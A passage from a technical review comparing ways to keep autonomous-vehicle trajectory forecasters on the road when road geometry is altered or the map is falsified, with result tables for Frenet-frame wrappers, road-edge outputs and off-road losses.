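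*FeaXDrive* (2026), another planner, also uses the vehicle's outline, but corrects the path while generating it. At each step, if the outline leaves the road or comes too close to the edge, the software pushes the path back. This correction uses the road in the current scene, so it could help on a bend absent from the network's training data, but it would push a path onto a false road in the same way.

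Chao, Haß and colleagues (2026), in *Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections*, penalised the distance to the nearest lane centre instead of the road edge. This is stricter, because a vehicle changing lanes is on the road but far from any lane centre. Their network predicts positions relative to the vehicle, while the lane centres were in map coordinates, about a kilometre from the map's origin. Comparing the two directly gave a loss of about 1,050 m for every forecast, good or bad, so the loss provided no useful training signal.

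It is unclear whether the corrected loss helped. Chao and colleagues write that adding the map loss and a collision loss cut the average error of two-second forecasts by 18.6%, to 0.79 m, but their table shows an increase from 0.55 to 0.94 m. All their data came from a single junction in Munich, and they did not test altered roads.

### Straightening the lane

The wrapper that Hallgarten and colleagues put around LaneGCN and MultiPath++ changes the coordinates and leaves the networks' design alone:

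1. Find the closest lane whose direction is within 45 degrees of the vehicle's, and follow it for 110 m. At each fork, make a separate centreline for each branch.
2. For each centreline, convert the whole scene to a Frenet frame with the vehicle at distance zero.
3. Run the forecaster on each version of the scene, to get six paths per centreline.
4. Convert the paths back to x–y coordinates.
5. Give each centreline a probability and keep the six most probable paths, skipping any that ends within 1 m of one already chosen.

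During training, the wrapper uses only the centreline closest to the path that the vehicle really took.

The second step projects each point p onto the centreline. If the nearest centreline point p̃ lies on the segment that starts at corner p_J, the coordinates are

s = ‖p₂ − p₁‖ + … + ‖p_J − p_{J−1}‖ + ‖p̃ − p_J‖

d = ±‖p − p̃‖

The coordinate s is the distance along the lane, and d is the distance to one side, here positive to the left. The wrapper subtracts the vehicle's own s so that the vehicle is at s = 0.

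The table applies this to the example smooth turn, where the lane bends left from 5 m ahead. All values are in metres.

| Point | x–y coordinates | Frenet coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Lane centre where the curve ends | (15, 2) | (15.3, 0) |
| Lane centre 20 m ahead | (20, 5) | (21.2, 0) |
| Lane centre 28 m ahead | (28, 9.8) | (30.5, 0) |
| Endpoint of a forecast that goes straight on | (28, 0) | (25.5, −8.4) |

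In the Frenet frame, the bent lane's centre has a second coordinate of zero, as it would on a straight road. If the network continues the recent motion and predicts (28, 0) in that frame, the wrapper converts this to (25.9, 8.5), which is in the middle of the lane.

The bent lane doesn't look exactly straight, because the attack narrows it. On the sloping part, a road edge that was 3 m to the right appears 2.6 m away. Hallgarten and colleagues also replaced the direction of each map point with the lane's curvature, so the network can still detect an upcoming bend and predict that the vehicle will slow down.

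| Forecaster | Coordinates | minADE, original roads | ORP, original roads | ORP, single turn | ORP, double turn | ORP, ripple road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | x–y | 0.645 m | 0.7% | 38.2% | 63.9% | 61.2% |
| LaneGCN | Frenet | 0.737 m | 1.1% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| MultiPath++ | x–y | 0.772 m | 1.7% | 65.5% | 67.1% | 72.9% |
| MultiPath++ | Frenet | 0.837 m | 1.2% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.5% |

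The off-road probability fell by more than 90% in every case. But the scene attack is close to a best case for this repair, because it shifts the lanes sideways while keeping their connections, and the Frenet frame roughly reverses that shift. It would not correct for an unfamiliar junction or a missing lane in the same way.

The low ORP also has little to do with what the networks learned. Hallgarten and colleagues' fixed-acceleration baseline, which uses no network, had an ORP of 0% to 1.1% on altered roads with Frenet coordinates. The networks did improve accuracy, with LaneGCN's best mode averaging 1.0 to 1.2 m from the pseudo-label, compared with about 2.2 m for the baseline.

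LaneGCN's most probable endpoint still missed the pseudo-label by over 2 m in 70–86% of altered scenes, depending on the shape of the bend. The pseudo-labels may cause many of these misses. On the example bend, the pseudo-label ends about 2.5 m ahead of a vehicle that follows the lane at a constant 9.3 m/s, so a forecast of exactly that motion would count as a miss.

### What the wrapper costs

On original roads, minADE rose by 14% for LaneGCN and 8% for MultiPath++. Hallgarten and colleagues acknowledge a slight decrease in accuracy in their conclusion, although they write in the abstract that the off-road reduction came "without sacrificing average performance".

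Part of the accuracy loss comes from dividing six paths among several lanes. When the researchers gave the wrapper the lane the vehicle would take, LaneGCN's minADE was 0.716 m. Perfect lane choice would therefore recover less than a quarter of LaneGCN's lost accuracy, compared with nearly half of MultiPath++'s.

The wrapper can also miss a branch if a vehicle has just passed the point where a lane divides, because the first step assigns the vehicle to one branch and leaves out the other. In one published example, the wrapper found only the lane going straight, but the network still predicted the right turn, as a large sideways departure from that lane. In other cases, a few points on such paths were slightly off the road. Hallgarten and colleagues found that most of the remaining off-road predictions came from mistakes in finding the relevant lanes.

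Because d can take any value, the network can also predict lane changes and illegal manoeuvres, and the researchers show examples of both. But this also means nothing strictly prevents a predicted path from leaving the road.

Each candidate lane needs its own version of the scene. If a car is forecasting 20 vehicles with three candidate lanes each, the network processes 60 scenes. Hallgarten and colleagues run all the versions in one batch, which saves time on parallel hardware but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. They say the wrapper slows forecasts slightly but don't give a figure.

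### Does straightening help on real roads?

Ye, Zhou and Wang tested a similar idea, Frenet+, on real recorded traffic (*Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, 2023). They described each Argoverse scene by 21 features, such as how sharply the lane bends, and sorted the scenes into ten groups. They trained the forecasters on seven groups and kept the other three, with 66,412 scenes, for testing. This is the earlier benchmark that Navarro and colleagues mention.

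Frenet+ uses a single centreline for each vehicle, chosen by comparing its history with every lane nearby:

S₁ = 1 / (average distance between the history and the lane)

S₂ = the same, after moving the lane sideways so that it passes through the vehicle

S₁ is high for a lane close to the vehicle, and S₂ is high for a lane with the same shape as the vehicle's recent path. The method picks the lane with the highest sum. At a fork ahead, both branches share the lane that the vehicle has driven along so far, so their scores are equal and its past path doesn't distinguish them. Hallgarten and colleagues' wrapper avoids this problem by following both branches.

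The table gives minADE in metres.

| Forecaster | Coordinates | Familiar groups | Withheld groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | x–y | 0.715 | 0.765 | +7.0% |
| LaneGCN | Frenet | 0.722 | 0.733 | +1.6% |
| WIMP | x–y | 0.751 | 0.831 | +10.7% |
| WIMP | Frenet | 0.760 | 0.772 | +1.6% |
| HiVT | x–y | 0.764 | 0.860 | +12.5% |
| HiVT | Frenet | 0.776 | 0.788 | +1.6% |

The gap between familiar and withheld groups almost disappeared, mostly because errors on the withheld groups fell by 4–8%. Errors on the familiar groups rose by less than 2%.

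These results are valuable because they come from real drivers on real roads and don't depend on pseudo-labels. The improvements are much smaller than on altered roads, probably because the withheld roads were much less extreme. Ye and colleagues report no off-road rates and did not run the scene attack.

LaneGCN's accuracy on familiar roads fell by about 1% here, compared with 14% in Hallgarten and colleagues' test. Frenet+ places all six paths along one centreline, but that can't explain the whole difference, because LaneGCN's minADE with the wrapper was still 11% higher than normal when the researchers gave it the correct lane.

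### Predicting between the road's edges

Abouelazm and colleagues made it almost impossible for HPTR to predict an off-road path. Their method searches the lane graph for every direction the vehicle may legally take, such as straight on or right. For each direction, it traces the outermost left and right edges, smooths them, and places a point every metre along each edge for up to 150 m. It keeps at most six pairs of edges.

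The network doesn't predict positions. For each pair of matching points, L on the left edge and R on the right, it predicts a weight w between 0 and 1, which gives a point on the path:

p = wL + (1 − w)R

Suppose a straight road has its left edge 6 m to the vehicle's left and its right edge 3 m to its right. Twenty metres ahead, L = (20, 6) and R = (20, −3). A weight of 1/3 gives

p = (20, 6/3 − 3 × 2/3) = (20, 0)

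which is straight ahead, in the middle of the vehicle's lane. The example smooth turn moves both edges 5 m to the left at that distance, so L = (20, 11) and R = (20, 2). The same weight now gives

p = (20, 11/3 + 2 × 2/3) = (20, 5)

which is the middle of the same lane on the bent road. The network can repeat what it learned on straight roads and still follow the bend. Even a bad weight only moves the point between the two edges. That keeps the point on the road unless something such as a traffic island lies between them.

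The network also predicts how the vehicle will accelerate. A fixed formula then drives a simulated vehicle along the path by steering towards a point 10 m ahead, with curvature

κ = min(2|x_g| / 10², 0.3)

where x_g is how far that point lies to one side. A point 1 m to the side gives a curvature of 0.02 per metre, or a turn with a radius of 50 m.

Abouelazm and colleagues describe the resulting paths as physically feasible, but their method limits acceleration and curvature separately. This rules out impossible steering but still allows a vehicle to corner at an impossible speed. At 9.3 m/s, the highest permitted curvature would require a sideways acceleration of 26 m/s², almost four times what the scene attack allows.

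On the 100 Argoverse 2 scenes, the new version reduced HPTR's off-road rate from 29.5% to 0% on smooth turns, from 51.5% to 1% on double turns, and from 61% to 0.3% on ripple roads. Across all bends, the rate fell from 66% to 1%, and the share of off-road points fell from 26% to 0.3%. The researchers traced the remaining off-road points to small errors from smoothing the edges.

Accuracy on ordinary scenes dropped a little, with minADE rising from 0.88 to 0.95 m, minFDE from 1.71 to 1.82 m, and the miss rate from 26% to 30%. Predicting acceleration and steering seems to be the main cause, because a version of HPTR with a motion model but no road edges had an even higher minADE of 1.10 m. But the final error of the most probable path fell slightly, from 5.60 to 5.51 m.

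The edges helped most on left U-turns, which were absent from the training data. They cut the best mode's final error from 20.2 to 3.8 m, but every version of HPTR still missed the true endpoint by more than 2 m in all of these cases.

Abouelazm and colleagues argue that their method handles lane changes better than a Frenet frame does, because one pair of edges can enclose several lanes. But an illegal turn falls outside all the permitted pairs, so the network can't predict it. The search for edges also failed in 0.28% of Argoverse 2 scenes because of gaps in the map.

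### Ready-made paths

A forecaster can also start from candidate paths. Lee and colleagues gave their traffic generator, Path Diffuser, candidates that follow each nearby lane at various constant speeds and sideways offsets. On bent maps, they also pulled each generated path towards its nearest candidate.

On bent maps, the full Path Diffuser's trajectories ended an average of 1.52 m to the side of the lane centre, compared with 1.90 m for the version without candidates. But their average error against the bent recordings was higher, at 3.07 m compared with 2.60 m. Lee and colleagues' headline result, a 1.62-fold improvement in road compliance, seems to be measured against the plain diffusion baseline, whose vehicles mostly stood still.

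A generator is supposed to invent varied traffic instead of repeating the recording, so a larger average error isn't necessarily a fault. But it does make the results weak evidence about how well candidate paths would help a forecaster.

*LAMP* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to the forecaster MTR. Its network first learns 64 typical path shapes from recorded driving. For each scene, a selector keeps the 16 that best fit the lanes the vehicle can reach. The selector's training target gives shape k a share proportional to e^(−d_k), where d_k is the distance in metres from the shape's end to the nearest reachable lane. A shape that ends 2 m from a lane gets about 14% of the share of one that ends on it.

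On ordinary Argoverse 2 scenes, the share of modes that stayed on the drivable area rose from 92.5% to 94.2%, and the share that also followed lane connections and other traffic rules rose from 66.5% to 77.4%. minADE worsened from 0.84 to 0.90 m. Each forecast took 8% longer, 36.5 milliseconds instead of 33.8.

Han and colleagues did not run the scene attack, and their method may help less there. Its path shapes come from recorded driving, so possibly none of them fits an unfamiliar bend. The selector checks only where a path ends, so it could choose one that cuts across the verge but finishes in the right lane.

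They also tried using the map to adjust the shapes themselves. This raised the share of modes on the drivable area to 98.3%, but it reduced the average distance between the modes' endpoints from 16.2 to 10.4 m because the forecasts concentrated on following the lane. They left this change out of the final version.

### How the repairs compare

The off-road figures can't be ranked precisely because they were measured differently, but the gap between the penalties and the two redesigned outputs is too large for that difference to explain.

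| Repair | Altered roads | minADE on ordinary roads | Extra computing for a forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-road loss | summed overshoot down 15–59% | −7% to 0% | none | nothing checks the path on a new road |
| All three losses | summed overshoot down 15–34% | −1% to +5% | none | nothing checks the path on a new road |
| Frenet wrapper | ORP from 38–73% to 3–4% | +8% to +14% | one run per candidate lane | misses branches the vehicle has just passed |
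| Frenet+ | not tested | +1% to +2% | coordinate conversion | must choose one lane from the history |
| Road edges | HOR from 66% to 1% | +8% | edge search, time not reported | can't predict illegal manoeuvres |
| LAMP | not tested | +7% | 8% more time | checks only the end of each shape |

The off-road loss is an easy improvement for a developer who can't change the network. Lane coordinates or road edges are clearly better for unfamiliar bends. The loss of benchmark accuracy is probably acceptable if the map is reliable, since 6 to 9 cm of average error matters much less than predicting that a car will miss a bend.

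### What if the map is false?

The repairs that work best on altered roads depend on the map being correct. When the map shows the example bend and a vehicle is travelling at 9.3 m/s, a forecaster that follows the lane predicts an endpoint of (25.9, 8.5), and one that ignores the map predicts (28, 0). If the road really bends and the driver follows it at constant speed, the first forecast is exact and the second is wrong by 8.8 m. If someone has added the bend to the map of a straight road, the errors are reversed.

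The claim that a falsified map would harm a repaired forecaster's predictions more is an inference. Rahimi and Alahi, Hallgarten and colleagues, and Abouelazm and colleagues tested altered roads, and Zheng and colleagues tested falsified maps, but none of them tested both. Running both tests on LaneGCN, with and without the Frenet wrapper, would settle the question for that repair.

The off-road loss probably adds the least danger, because the network can still ignore the map. A network that must predict between two road edges cannot predict a straight path if both edges bend away. Gogoi and colleagues describe a similar danger with maps built from camera data, where a forecaster that treats the map as certain would confidently follow a turn that exists only because of sensor noise.

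Small map shifts could have different effects in a Frenet frame. If an attacker moves a whole lane 1 m to the left, the vehicle appears 1 m to the right of the lane's centre. A forecast that keeps this offset returns to the correct position when the wrapper converts it back. But if the shift starts ahead of the vehicle, the forecast moves 1 m sideways with the lane. If neighbouring lane points move in opposite directions, the coordinate system becomes jagged.

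In the closest experiment, *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested three forecasters after deleting up to 10% of the map points around the vehicle's true path. Errors increased several-fold for DenseTNT and for PRIME, which generates its paths in a Frenet frame. They rose by only 20–30% for the paper's own forecaster, which also considers sideways movements that don't follow a lane. The result fits the inference, although the three forecasters differ in other ways and the experiment tested missing lanes rather than false ones.

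A simple hedge against a misleading map is to keep one predicted path that ignores it. *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2020) predicts one path along each candidate lane and at least one that continues the vehicle's current motion. The motion-based path got a probability of 2% in an example where the lane explained the vehicle's motion well, and 27% in another where the lane fitted less well.

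If the motion-based path always kept a probability of at least 10%, a forecaster would have a correct path available when someone falsified the map of a straight road. But on a road that actually bends, that path would leave the road, so ORP could not fall below 10%. The forecaster also can't use the vehicle's motion to correct the probabilities until the vehicle reaches the bend.

Training with incomplete maps might also reduce the dependence. *NavMapFusion* (2025) combines a navigation map with sensor data to build a more detailed map. It relied so heavily on the navigation map that it did worse with over 70% of the lines missing than with no navigation map. Randomly removing 10% of the lines during training made it more robust and kept its accuracy competitive when the map was complete. A forecaster might benefit in the same way, but training with missing lanes wouldn't necessarily make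 it more robust to false ones.

Other vehicles can provide the evidence that the target vehicle's history lacks. *What-If Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), which introduced WIMP, proposes flagging places where accurate forecasts repeatedly disagree with the mapped lanes, and giving those lanes less weight. If ten cars have driven straight across a mapped bend, the map is probably wrong. This could correct a stored map over time, but it would not protect the first car to arrive after someone changed the map.
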